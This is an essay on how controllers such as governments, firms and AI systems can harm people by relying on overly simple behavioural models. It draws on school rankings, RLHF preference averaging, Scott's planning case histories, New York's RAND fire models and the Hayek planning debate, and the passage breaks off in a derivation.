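# When AI systems manage people using models of behaviour that are too simple

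## What it means for a model of people to be too simple

Governments, companies and, increasingly, AI systems manage large groups of people from a distance. A ministry ranks schools and sends money to the best. An online shop sets prices for customers its staff will never meet. Each is a *controller*, meaning anyone or anything that acts on a group of people to bring about an outcome, and each relies on a *behavioural model*, a set of assumptions about how people act and respond. Some controllers write these assumptions down as equations, but more often the assumptions are implicit in a rule or a piece of software. Language models also contain such assumptions. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for behavioural tests of AI systems, lists a tendency to over-assume that people are rational as one of language models' known faults.

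An old criticism of controllers is that they do harm because their models of behaviour are too simple. The argument has three steps. First, the model leaves something out. Second, the controller therefore misreads its data, confusing *signal* (variation with a stable cause that matters for the decision) with *noise* (chance variation that will not repeat). Third, it acts on the misreading and damages the system it manages. Proving that a model is crude establishes only the first step, and harm may not follow. The missing factor may not matter, a cautious controller may notice that it has too little data and hold back, or a mistaken action may be easy to undo.

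### Too simple for what?

Every model of people leaves almost everything out. According to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, this is because nobody can coordinate millions of people without compressing their relationships into something manageable. Complexity scientists call such a compression a coarse-graining, and the political scientist James C. Scott called the state's version legibility. Discarding the detail produces statistical noise at best and systematic error at worst, according to the essay.

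So leaving things out does not by itself make a model too simple. The philosopher of science Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that a model is adequate only for a purpose, and only in combination with a particular user, method and set of circumstances. On the stricter of her two definitions, a model is adequate if people who use it in a given kind of situation are very likely to achieve their purpose. One of her examples is a storm-surge model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict whether the sea will pass a hazardous level in the next 48 hours. It could be adequate for that purpose in today's climate but inadequate in a different one. Parker also warns that a good fit to past observations leads users to trust the model's other results too much, when its simplifications may have made those results wrong.

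Whether a model of people is too simple depends on what it is used for. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, two groups of residents slightly prefer neighbours of their own kind, and sharply divided neighbourhoods result. Törnberg and Uitermark (2026), in *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, grant that the model reveals one mechanism, but object that it assumes the two groups and their preferences, which a study of a real city would have to explain. The model is fine as a thought experiment but too simple as a basis for housing policy, because it leaves out property, race and state power, all of which a housing authority would need to know about.

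### Noise taken for signal

Suppose a ministry ranks schools by the share of pupils who pass an exam, and all the schools are equally good, so every pupil has a 70% chance of passing. The schools' pass rates will still differ by chance. The standard deviation of a school's pass rate, the usual measure of spread, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), where n is the number of pupils. That is about 10 percentage points for a school with 20 pupils and about 2 points for a school with 500.

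The difference matters at the top and bottom of the table. A school with 20 pupils has about an 11% chance of a pass rate of 85% or higher, and about the same chance of 55% or lower. For a school with 500 pupils, either result would be seven standard deviations from the true rate of 70%, which in practice never happens. With a hundred schools of each size, the ministry should expect about eleven small schools at the top, about eleven at the bottom, and every large school in the middle. If it sends prizes to the top schools and inspectors to the bottom ones, it will misread next year's results too. Both groups will drift back towards 70%, so it will look as though inspections improve schools and prizes make them worse.

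Real data show this pattern. In *The Most Dangerous Equation* (2007), the statistician Wainer describes fifth-grade reading scores that he and a colleague examined from 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 best schools were among the 50 smallest, four times as many as one would expect if size made no difference, but so were nine of the 50 worst. The equation in the title is the rule that the spread of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Wainer blames ignorance of this rule for the American drive to break up large high schools, which the Gates Foundation backed heavily before changing course in 2005. The scores are good evidence that people could misread such data, but weaker evidence that misreading led to the spending, because supporters of small schools had other arguments, which Wainer sets aside.

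Real schools do differ, so a real ranking mixes signal with noise. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, the economists Kane and Staiger (2002) showed how to measure the mixture using the correlation between successive yearly changes in a school's score. If scores move only by luck, a good year raises that year's change and lowers the next by the same amount, so the correlation is −0.5. If all changes last, it is 0. For fourth-grade maths in North Carolina it was −0.37, which implies that about 74% of the variance in yearly changes was temporary. The state honoured the 25 schools with the largest gains each year. Over four years, schools in the smallest tenth were 23 times as likely to make that list as schools in the largest tenth, although average gains did not differ significantly by size.

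In a paper for the Brookings Institution, Kane and Staiger (2002) pointed out that if officials use such rankings to find the best teaching methods, virtually every educational philosophy will eventually be endorsed. A simple partial remedy is to average each school's scores over several years. With suitable weights, this more than doubled the share of variation in later performance that Kane and Staiger could predict, and a plain average usually achieved more than half of that improvement.

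### Signal taken for noise

The opposite mistake is to dismiss *heterogeneity*, real and lasting differences between people, as chance. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulates a setting that makes this mistake easy to see. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. One group of simulated raters prefers answers of 20 to 35 words, another prefers 60 to 90, and each group's choices are consistent about 85% of the time. An answer of average length, about 51 words, suits neither group.

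Pooling the choices themselves is just as misleading. Suppose 50 raters from each group choose between a short answer and a long one, and about 85% of one group and 15% of the other pick the short answer. Overall, 50% of the choices are for the short answer. An analyst who assumes that all raters share one taste will decide that nobody cares about length or that the raters were careless. With 60 raters who like short answers and 40 who like long ones, the overall figure is 57%. The analyst then reports a mild general preference for brevity, the developer makes all answers short, and the 40 raters who like long answers get ones they would reject about 85% of the time.

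Adding raters would not expose the error, because a hundred people with no preference and two opposed groups of fifty produce the same split if each person chooses only once. Asking the same people repeatedly would distinguish the two cases. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when data can show whether disagreement reflects lasting differences or indifference hidden by a forced choice, and treats this question as one that comes before any choice of training method. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds ambiguous wording and differing interpretations to the causes of disagreement. Developers mostly skip the question of what disagreement reflects. According to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), they average preferences and treat disagreement as noise.

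Researchers can make the same mistake about individuals. When a study of, say, health habits explains little of what people do, researchers tend to blame missing variables, crude measurement or randomness. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* suggests that the statistical model's assumptions could also be to blame, such as the assumption that patterns across many people also describe one person over time.

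A difference between people can be real and still be of no use for a decision, so the slogan in this literature that heterogeneity is signal goes a little too far. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls heterogeneity "part of the target specification", which is fair where the aim is to give people what they want. *The heterogeneity of psychiatric symptoms and disorders*, an editorial on psychiatric research, also argues that differences between patients are signal, but it reports that patients' motivational profiles did not predict how well they functioned in the community.

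### Which mistake does a simple model make?

The usual form of the criticism, that simple models make controllers see structure in chance, has a problem. Statistics teaches something close to the reverse. A flexible model, with many adjustable parameters, can bend to fit every accident in its data, and then it predicts new cases badly. That is *overfitting*. A model with few parameters cannot bend that far. Its typical fault is *underfitting*: it misses patterns that are really there and files them under chance. (Statisticians have a formula for the trade-off, which splits the error into bias and variance.)

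The two worked examples show this. In the ministry's case, the simplest possible model, one pass rate for all schools, is exactly right, and a ministry that believed it would never reward a school for being lucky. The ranking relies on a more complicated model, which estimates a separate quality for every school from a single year. In the raters' case, the simple model, which assumes that all raters share one taste, is the one that fails.

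Making a rule more sensitive to differences between groups can make things worse. California gave awards to schools only if every sufficiently large racial, ethnic or disadvantaged group of pupils in the school met an improvement target. Kane and Staiger compare this to flipping a coin for each group and paying only the schools that get heads every time. Among the smallest schools, racially mixed ones were about half as likely to win as homogeneous ones, even though their overall scores had grown slightly more, so a rule meant to protect minorities gave districts a reason to segregate.

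Forecasting experiments can measure both mistakes, reacting to noise and missing real change, by how much of the latest surprise a forecaster carries into the next forecast. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment of this kind with language models in place of people. In the original experiment's stable setting, where surprises were temporary, the right share to carry over was 0, and people used 0.59. In the unstable setting, where most changes lasted, the right share was 0.94, and people used 0.89. All the language models reacted less than the people had, so they responded less to noise but, in the unstable setting, missed more of the real change.

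Still, some simple models do treat noise as signal, because they leave out chance. Early versions of the No Child Left Behind Act, the American school law of 2001, would have penalised schools whose scores failed to rise every year. North Carolina's scores were climbing faster than almost any other state's, yet more than 98% of its schools would have failed under the rule because they did not improve in both reading and maths five years running. Congress rewrote the rule after researchers analysed the scores, so the chain stopped before the third step.

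Leaving out context can have the same effect. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt imagines an analyst who infers people's tastes from the drinks they buy, without any record of the weather. People want cold drinks on warm days. If something in the records happens to correlate with temperature, the analyst may mistake it for a cause of the taste for cold drinks, which is a false signal. The analyst may instead, or also, treat the swings in demand as extra uncertainty about what people like, which turns a real signal into noise.

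The controller may also leave its own influence out of its model. When Kentucky tested science in fourth grade and maths in fifth, teachers moved their hours to match. Fourth-grade maths scores later rose four times as much on Kentucky's own test as on a national one. The extra gain had a cause, so it was not noise in the strict sense, but an official who forgets that teachers respond to tests will mistake it for learning. A *feedback loop* exists when a controller's actions shape the data it next learns from. Unlike atoms, people read what others write about them and change their behaviour, as Törnberg and Uitermark stress.

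### Too little data, the wrong model, the wrong goal

Controllers can misjudge people for reasons that have little to do with simplicity, and the remedies differ. The most common reason is too little data, as with the school of 20 pupils, and data from more pupils or more years will fix it.

More data will not fix a *misspecified* model. Steinhardt calls a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters matches the true distribution, and misspecified if none does. He gives the example of a straight line fitted to a curve. Suppose output rises with the length of a shift up to eight hours and then falls. A manager who has seen only short shifts, even a million of them, will fit a rising line and expect a fourteen-hour shift to produce more than an eight-hour one. The line predicts output well for short shifts, but it fails when the manager relies on it to lengthen them.

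Misspecification is also nearly universal. The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks there are very few situations where anyone should believe a model is well-specified (notebook, *Misspecification in Statistical Models*). How much harm misspecification does depends on which error the model contains. *Learning about informativeness* (2024) surveys economic theory on people who learn by watching one another. In some of these models slight misspecification does no harm, but in others a slight error about other people's preferences makes the learning fail completely. In one result, people do better when they slightly underrate how well informed others are.

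A controller with the right kind of model and unlimited data can still stay wrong. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, study decision makers who learn only from the results of their own actions. One of their cases is a seller setting a price. Suppose true demand is 1 minus the price, there are no production costs, and the seller believes demand is 4/3 minus twice the price. The seller then charges 1/3 and expects sales of 2/3, which is also what actual sales average at that price. The seller therefore goes on thinking customers are twice as sensitive to price as they are, and earns about 11% less than the best price, 1/2, would bring. Kaji and colleagues prove that even a seller who values experiments can stay near such a belief with probability close to one, if the seller starts out near it and confident enough. They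 acknowledge that outside data or compulsory experiments could correct the belief.

Last, the controller may understand people well but pursue the wrong goal. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the controller cares about. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites researchers at Netflix who wanted AI systems to make good art and measured this by hours of engagement. A perfect model of viewers would have raised the hours without helping the researchers get better art. In Chicago, scores in science and social studies stalled or fell after the city began to judge schools on maths and reading. Critics often treat this failure and the use of crude behavioural models as the same problem, but a better model of people makes this failure worse, because the controller gets better at achieving what it measures.

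Several kinds of evidence bear on whether simple models lead controllers to cause harm. Case histories, official inquiries and audits of working systems document harm, but they rarely reveal what a richer model would have done. Theorems and mathematical models show which misreadings are possible. Large prediction tests and experiments with simulated people measure how much of human behaviour any model captures.

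## Case histories of planning from simplified models

James C. Scott collected the best-known case histories in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Most are about twentieth-century governments that redesigned farms, villages or cities from the centre and did great damage. Scott restated the book's argument in *The Trouble with the View from Above*, a 2010 essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound.

Scott's *Seeing Like a State* begins with early states that had only a vague idea of how many people they ruled, what those people owned and what they harvested. Officials therefore either demanded too much, which set off flight or revolt, or failed to collect what was there. Surnames, standard measures, land registers and censuses were all ways of making society legible to the state. Scott gives the example of a road in Connecticut that people in Durham call the Guilford Road and people in Guilford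 call the Durham Road. Several nearby towns also have a Durham Road of their own. Locals understand these names, but they would confuse an ambulance dispatcher, so the state calls the road Route 77, a simplification that could save a life.

A simple measure can also change the thing officials want to measure. From the 1790s France taxed houses by their windows and doors. An assessor could count these from the street, and their number was a good guide to the size of a house. Peasants responded by building houses with fewer openings. The treasury made up the lost revenue by raising the rate per opening, but the damage to rural health lasted for more than a century, according to Scott. The error harmed the peasants rather than the treasury, so the tax office had little reason to notice it.

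Scott uses *mētis*, a Greek word for the cunning of Odysseus, to mean the practical knowledge that people pick up by doing a job in a particular place. Most of it is hard to write down as rules, and central schemes discard it. Formal systems depend on this knowledge more than their designers realise. Scott gives the example of a work-to-rule strike, in which workers can bring a factory to a halt by following its rulebook exactly.

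Scott does not think that simplification alone causes disasters. The book names four conditions that have to come together:

- the state has made nature and society legible;
- its planners hold what Scott calls a high-modernist ideology, a strong confidence that experts can redesign society scientifically;
- the state is authoritarian, and willing and able to use force to carry out the design;
- civil society is too weak to resist.

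Only the first two of Scott's conditions concern what planners know or believe, so even on his account a crude model is just one factor. It is also a common one, since every modern government meets the first condition.

### The German forests

Scott uses forestry to illustrate how states manage people. In the eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much revenue the crown's forests could yield each year. Foresters marked out sample plots, sorted the trees into five size classes and estimated the timber in each class by treating a trunk as a cone. They then counted the trees of each class in a representative section. They combined these figures with assumptions about growth to produce tables, which they used to plan the largest harvest they thought the forest could sustain.

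The tables left out everything that brought the crown no money. That included leaves for fodder and thatch, fruit and nuts, kindling, bark for medicines and sap for resin, all of which local people used. It also included nearly all the plants, insects and birds.

The foresters' poor description of the forest did no harm until they rebuilt the forest to fit it. They planted Norway spruce or Scotch pine in straight rows, all of one age, and cleared away the underbrush and dead wood. Work crews could follow a few simple rules, and timber merchants could buy uniform logs. For nearly a century the new forests gave steady yields at low cost, and German forestry became the world standard.

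The planted trees depended on nutrients that the old forest had built up in the soil. By clearing the litter and fallen wood, the foresters had driven out many of the insects, birds and mammals that help renew the soil. Once the stored nutrients ran out, growth fell steeply. Trees of one species and one age were also vulnerable to pests and storms. Forest managers ended up paying for fertilisers, insecticides and attempts to bring back the animals.

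The delay is the most instructive part of the case, because the first crop of trees gave good results and more data from it would not have exposed the mistake. In the same way, a manager could not learn the effects of long shifts from a million records of short ones. Scott gives no yields for the planted forests and no estimate of what the old ones would have earned if left alone, so the essay offers no comparison in money or timber. Nearly a century of cheap timber is a large benefit to weigh against the later losses, and a prince who cared only about revenue might have chosen the planted forests even if he had foreseen their decline.

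### Villages in Tanzania

Between 1973 and 1976, Julius Nyerere's government moved about five million rural Tanzanians into new villages. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), the economist Brad DeLong's review of James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, summarises Scott's account of the policy. Nyerere had plausible reasons for it. A poor state could not bring schools, hospitals, clean water or tractors to families scattered across the countryside. It could also tax people more easily if they lived together.

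People lived where the soil was good, where they could guard their crops, or where their cattle had room to graze. Officials looking at a map saw the scattered homesteads as disorder and, in the terms used earlier, mistook signal for noise. The new villages often stood on poor soil, or beside all-weather roads on land that the settlers did not know how to farm. Farmers lived too far from their fields to keep off pests. Crowding encouraged cholera and livestock disease, and herding cattle to a single place ruined the pasture. Scott thinks things would have been worse if the state had been stronger, or if peasants had been less skilled at running away, smuggling and dragging their feet.

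The villages are a better example of a controller with a bad model of people than the forests are, but force also contributed to the damage. Nyerere was willing to insist that farmers grow a set acreage of a crop until they saw the benefit. If the villages had been voluntary, families who knew the land was bad could have stayed away, and the same wrong model would have done much less damage.

Soviet collectivisation, another of Scott's cases, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a bad model or a bad goal caused the harm. Scott thinks new archival evidence has made the high estimates of around 10 million deaths more credible. The collective farms produced food inefficiently, but they let the state seize grain, hold down rural wages and break the peasants politically. Scott concludes that the policy worked for Stalin. A more accurate model of peasants might only have helped the state control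 them.

### New York's fire models

New York's fire companies are a harder case, because the model was explicit, the city was a democracy and people still disagree about what happened. Between 1963 and 1968 the city's yearly fire alarms rose from 116,000 to 227,000, and some companies, each a single vehicle and its crew, went out more than 8,000 times a year. In 1968 Mayor John Lindsay's administration hired the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with a background in military planning, and together they set up the New York City-RAND Institute. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) is an insider's history of the work, since Kolesar was one of the modellers.

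Kolesar asked why there was no simple law for how many fire companies an area needs. Edward Blum, who led the project, replied at once that response distance falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of companies, because distance scales with the square root of area. The idea took months to develop and test. *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances* (Kolesar and Blum, 1973) supported it with theory, simulations and measurements.

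The reasoning is short. If N companies are spread evenly over A square miles, each covers A/N square miles, and a patch of that size is about √(A/N) miles across. The average distance to a fire should therefore be some constant times √(A/N). Companies that are already out cannot respond, so Walker (1975), in *The Deployment of Emergency Services*, a guide to the RAND models, subtracts them:

D = k √(A / (M − b))

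Here D is the average distance in miles, M is the number of companies stationed in the area and b is the average number that are busy. For vehicles that start from fire stations, k is about 0.55.

To turn distance into time, the institute had 15 units record more than 2,000 runs in the summer of 1971. A fire engine is still accelerating on a short run and cruises on a long one, so there are two formulas. With D in miles and T in minutes, Walker's average values give:

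T = 2.10 √D for runs up to 0.38 miles

T = 0.65 + 1.70 D for longer runs

The second formula implies a cruising speed of about 35 miles an hour.

In a made-up example, two districts each cover four square miles. The first has ten companies, one of which is out at any given time, and the second has four that are rarely out. Under these formulas, closing one company adds about 2 seconds to the average run in the first district and about 9 seconds in the second. Anyone who wants to protect average response times will therefore close a company in the first district, even though it probably has ten companies because it has more fires.

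In November 1972 the fire department disbanded six of its 375 companies and permanently moved seven others. It also began sending fewer companies in the initial response to alarms that seemed less serious in the districts with the most fires. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (Ignall, Kolesar, Swersey and colleagues, 1975) reported savings of more than $5 million a year, lighter workloads and a fairer spread of companies. More closings followed as the city's finances collapsed. By 1978, according to Green and Kolesar, the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies.

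### Did the models help to burn the Bronx?

Large parts of the South Bronx and other poor areas burned in the 1970s. The epidemiologists Deborah and Rodrick Wallace argue in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), an excerpt from their 1998 book, that the cuts to fire cover set off an epidemic of building fires, which contributed to an epidemic of abandoned buildings.

RAND's critics object most that it judged plans by response times and by how often fire companies were available, rather than by deaths, injuries or buildings lost. The modellers knew of this gap. Thomson (2012), in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*, quotes their presumption that faster responses save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". The Wallaces cite an internal memo in which Ed Ignall, one of the modellers, proposed using fire records to find out how much difference a minute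 of response time made. RAND's study of damage and distance, *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977), appeared five years after the first closings. It was based on 115,000 building fires between 1968 and 1970, all of them before the closings began.

The Wallaces' other main criticism is of averaging. The institute sorted neighbourhoods into seven hazard classes and compared response times only within a class. A region faster than the average for its class could lose a company. This is reasonable if the regions in a class are alike, but the Wallaces say they were not. East Flatbush, Astoria and Riverdale shared a class despite differing in housing and density, and Greenwich Village counted as "valuable commercial". The average for a large, mixed region would hide a block of crowded tenements within it.

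Averaging over time causes a similar problem. In the example above, suppose that five of the first district's ten companies are out on calls one summer evening. Closing one company then adds about 6 seconds to the average run, compared with the 2 seconds the formula gave for an ordinary hour. The Wallaces acknowledge that RAND calculated peak hours separately, but they think it should have planned for the worst credible hour.

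Their complaint about the travel data now looks weaker. Eleven of the 15 units RAND timed worked in Lower Manhattan, and none was an engine company, but several other cities repeated the stopwatch experiment and got similar results. The RAND equation still appears in *Estimating the Travel Time of Fire Apparatus*, a guide from MTAS, a municipal advisory service in Tennessee. The model seems to have been a good description of how fast fire engines reach fires.

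The journalist Joe Flood brought the charge to a wider audience with his book *The Fires*. The publisher's summary attributes the fires, which displaced more than 600,000 people, entirely to the withdrawal of fire protection based on RAND's models. The book's explanation appears to be more complex, judging by *The Fires Next Time*, a review in the magazine New Politics. The review describes a "perfect storm" in which money was short, a mayor and a fire chief believed that rational management could do more with less, and the results of a computer model reassured them that the cuts were sound. It also criticises Flood for leaving out race.

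The Wallaces wrote to the journal *Management Science* about a paper by the RAND modeller Jan Chaiken. Their letter, *Communications—Rand-HUD Fire Models*, questioned the competence of the RAND team and of the whole profession. Chaiken and colleagues (1980) replied in the same journal, in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, that the Wallaces had been repeating these allegations for more than three years and that the letter was not really about Chaiken's paper, which barely mentioned New York.

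Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe has written a longer, point-by-point attack on Flood's book. Wolfe appears to be a relative of John O'Hagan, the fire chief whom Flood blames, but many of the points are easy to check. Flood says that one Bronx census tract had 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980. According to Wolfe, the census counted 836 housing units there in 1970 and 1,009 in 1980. Wolfe also reports that the Bronx gained ten fire companies between 1965 and 1977 and lost five, although a count that starts in 1965 includes the expansion of the late 1960s. Fire deaths across the city peaked at 310 in 1970, when the department had the most firefighters. In 1975, when it had nearly 3,000 fewer firefighters, 245 people died. The Wallaces had projected 340 deaths for 1976, and 289 people died.

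The number of deaths per fire can't show whether the Wallaces are right, because their charge is mainly about buildings. Wolfe cites a study that found 5.4 deaths per 1,000 building fires in 1972–1978, down from 6.1 in 1958–1971. But if slower responses let fires spread from one building to the next, there would be more fires, though not necessarily more deaths per fire.

The timing is a bigger problem for the critics, because the closings cannot have started the fire epidemic. Alarms had nearly doubled before the city closed any companies, and the Wallaces themselves date the epidemic's start to 1968. The closings may well have made it worse, but none of these figures shows how many buildings would have survived if the companies had stayed.

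### The model, the budget and the politics

The city's budget determined how much to cut. By 1974 the mayor's office was explicitly asking for closings, and the fire department used the models to choose the ones that would do the least harm. Accounts differ on how much the models mattered. RAND's summary of *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) describes the recent changes as "based partially" on its analysis. Walker calls the square-root law the principal model behind the 1972 decision, the Wallaces call RAND's allocation model the sole basis for it, and Wolfe insists that RAND was not present when the decision was made. Green and Kolesar write that the analysis also helped the city defeat lawsuits from the firefighters' union and the affected neighbourhoods.

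The Wallaces also argue that officials wanted to withdraw services from poor neighbourhoods, a policy that the city's housing chief, Roger Starr, openly proposed in 1976 as "planned shrinkage". This charge is in tension with their first, because if officials already wanted the cuts, the formulas were a cover for the decision rather than its cause, and a better model would have changed little. Politics also determined which cuts lasted. The Wallaces report that fire companies in white or integrated middle-class areas often reopened.

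The modellers' proposals were less crude than the city's practice in at least one respect. New York kept the same number of fire companies on duty around the clock, although fires peaked in the evening. The modellers designed several schedules that put more companies on duty when there were more fires, but the firefighters' union blocked them all.

Thomson's article contains the best evidence that judging areas by response time caused some of the harm. It examines six fire companies that New York closed in 2003 and another 20 that it planned to close in 2011. The mayor had changed and RAND was no longer involved, but the department still looked for places with fast responses. Of the 26 actual or planned closings, 21 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls. Responses were fast there because the city had earlier put companies where the danger was. Officials mistook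 this result of their own past decisions for a sign of spare capacity. This feedback loop would have misled them even if the travel formulas had been perfect.

Officials also have to choose between values, and that choice cannot be reduced to a formula. A later RAND model, which Walker describes, let them either give every region the same average travel time or minimise the average over all fires in the city. Suppose the first district in the example has ten times as many alarms as the second. Two extra seconds per run in the first district then add up to more delay than nine extra seconds per run in the second. An official who wants equal service would close the company in the first district, while one who wants the least total delay would close the company in the second.

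So the crude travel model was probably the smallest of New York's problems. The budget forced the city to make cuts, and its use of response times led it to cut in places with many fires. The planners had no model of what happens afterwards, when fires spread and landlords abandon their buildings. On this evidence, I think the cuts probably did harm, but how much is unknown.

In 2025, researchers began a five-year project to build the fire department a much more detailed model, a "digital shadow" that uses AI to simulate its emergency medical operations live (Columbia News, *Columbia and FDNY Work to Improve Emergency Response Across NYC*). Such a model should handle busy evenings far better than a square-root formula can, though officials will still have to choose how to measure performance.

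### Choosing only failures

Scott looked for disasters and found simplified plans behind them. But he also says that every large intervention needs simplification, including the delivery of welfare benefits, so successful plans are simplified too. If a thousand schemes relied on crude models and ten ended in catastrophe, an accurate book about those ten would still not show that the failure rate was 1%.

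DeLong asks why Scott's book opens with German forestry when Scott could have told a success story from England. English farmers of the agricultural revolution also simplified, but they kept testing the results. They experimented systematically with crop rotation and soil nutrients, and learned how to get high yields that lasted.

Vaccination is an even clearer success. A mass campaign gives nearly everyone the same vaccine and uses almost no information about them. It works because most differences between people do not matter for this purpose, and because health officials can count the cases of disease they want to reduce. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

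In the discussion that followed Scott's essay in Cato Unbound, the economist Donald Boudreaux accepts that standard names and measures destroy useful local knowledge, but argues that they let far more people trade and work together. DeLong argues that a state cannot protect people from local disorder if it cannot see them.

DeLong's review accepts Scott's case against central planning, but complains that economists such as Friedrich Hayek had made it decades earlier. DeLong mainly disagrees with Scott about companies. Scott holds that large businesses simplify as ruthlessly as states do, except that their simplifications must be profitable. DeLong calls this "undemonstrated". He argues that shoppers freely buy bland, machine-picked tomatoes because they are cheap, and that a firm that tries to eliminate its workers' practical skill usually fails and loses customers to firms that value it.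 This is a fair answer where customers can leave, but a weaker one for a company whose users have nowhere else to go, or for the French window tax, where the people who made the rule were not the ones it harmed.

The forests show that a simplified plan can succeed for decades while destroying what it depends on. Tanzania shows that practices that look disorderly to officials in the capital can have good reasons behind them. Neither case can show how often such failures happen. Nor can they show whether a richer model would have prevented them, because crude models and coercion always occur together in Scott's worst examples. New York used a crude measure without a dictatorship, so its residents could sue, protest and vote, and some of them got their fire companies back.

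## The argument over whether AI can know enough to plan for a society

Scott's planners worked from maps, censuses and sample plots. A planner with modern AI would have far more information, and economists disagree about whether it would be enough. Their argument is much older than electronic computers. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not choose sensibly between ways of producing things, because factories and machines would have no real prices without private owners to trade them. Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error, raising them for goods in short supply and cutting them for goods in surplus. Friedrich Hayek then moved the debate from prices to knowledge.

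### What Hayek thought planners could not know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argues that no single mind ever has all the facts needed to find the best use of a country's resources. If one did, he grants, the problem would be one of pure logic. Instead, the facts are spread among millions of people, in pieces that are incomplete and often contradict each other. Many of these facts would not count as scientific knowledge. A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows that a machine is standing idle or that a worker's skills would be more useful elsewhere. Later writers add that much of this knowledge is tacit, or hard to put into words, like Scott's *mētis*.

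The knowledge a planner needs also goes out of date. Hayek thinks that economic problems arise only because circumstances change, and that economists underrate change because they look at totals, which are much steadier than the details. He argues that the totals are steady and goods keep flowing because people keep adjusting, as when one supplier steps in as soon as another fails. In his view, there are too few random ups and downs for them to cancel out and produce this steadiness. A planner who takes steady totals as proof that the details are only random variation may see no harm in replacing the people whose adjustments keep the totals steady.

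Officials who compile statistics have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may determine what someone should do with a particular item. Hayek concludes that a central planner who relies on statistics must find a way to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

The man on the spot, by contrast, knows little about the rest of the economy, but prices give him enough information. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and people all over the world use less of it. Few of them know which happened, and they do not need to. A price is a very crude summary, and Hayek admires how little people need to know to use it, so he does not object to simple models in general. Prices work because the people who use them add their own local knowledge, which a central planner working from a summary does not have.

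### How much of this was about computing power

In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange recalled that Hayek and Lionel Robbins had called planning impractical because nobody could solve thousands of simultaneous equations. Lange replied that a computer could now solve them in less than a second. He saw the market as a slow, old-fashioned calculating device that caused booms and slumps as it moved towards a solution. But he accepted that some economic problems were too big for any computer, and he wanted to keep the market for consumer goods. Cockshott and Cottrell (1996), replying to Hayek's 1945 essay, went further and argued that modern information technology makes a fair and efficient planned economy possible.

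Hayek came to agree that computing power was not the main obstacle. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), he says that modern computers should make it easy to put the data into the formulas and derive a prediction, but that getting the data is hard. He gives the example of a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew the state of each player's attention, perceptions, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can find these things out. A spectator who knows the rules can still predict what kinds of moves the players will make. Hayek calls this a pattern prediction, and thinks that social science can rarely offer more.

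Planners cannot rely on averages, because the way the parts of an economy connect matters. A physicist can describe a gas by the average speed of its molecules, but a planner cannot tell from the average state of a country's suppliers which factory will stop when a particular supplier fails. In *Lesser degrees of explanation*, the philosopher Scheall calls the lack of facts Hayek's "data problem" and argues that Hayek's position also implies a separate "theory problem" with the models themselves. Sensors and records help only with the data problem.

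The lecture also gives Hayek's own example of a simple model doing harm. For thirty years governments had tried to prevent unemployment by keeping total spending high, because the statistics showed that spending and employment rose together. Hayek believed that the real cause of unemployment was a mismatch between what people wanted to buy and where people worked, and that distorted wages and prices kept this mismatch in place. Economists ignored this cause because they could not measure it. The spending policy then drew workers into jobs that could last only while inflation continued or even accelerated.

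Hayek's account of unemployment has all three steps of the argument against simple models, but he gives little evidence for it. He admits that no statistics could show how far actual wages were from the right ones, so nobody could show that the mismatch explained unemployment better than a lack of spending did. Economists may have trusted a correlation too much, but that does not make Hayek's explanation true.

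### The case that AI changes the answer

Much of what Hayek's shipper knew is now in a database. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI makes local knowledge *codifiable*, meaning that someone can store it, copy it and send it elsewhere. AI can read old paperwork, learn experts' habits from records of their work, and find patterns that no person could list. They point out that Walmart's headquarters can analyse detailed sales data from its shops and may understand local demand better than a shopkeeper would. This answers part of Hayek's objection to statistics, because a database can record each sale separately instead of lumping unlike things together.

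Brynjolfsson and Hitzig work out the consequences with a model of a firm. Suppose a headquarters and two café managers are deciding who should own the cafés. Each can put in effort that no contract could specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They divide the proceeds by the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory that pays each party the average of what it adds on joining the others, taken over every order in which the three could join. Each manager can work with headquarters, but the two managers cannot work together without it.

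A manager arrives last in two of the six orders, second after headquarters in one, and before headquarters in the other three. The reward for extra effort is therefore one third of what it adds to the whole business, plus one sixth of what it adds when the manager works only with headquarters, plus half of what it adds without headquarters. Ownership affects only the last two parts. Let *v* be what the effort adds when the manager and headquarters run that one café together.

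- If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which multiplies *v* by λ. A manager alone has no café and earns nothing. The two parts come to λv/6.
- If the managers own the cafés, the partnership yields *v*. A manager alone gets αv, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well a café does without headquarters. The two parts come to v/6 + αv/2.

Central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive when

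λ > 1 + 3α

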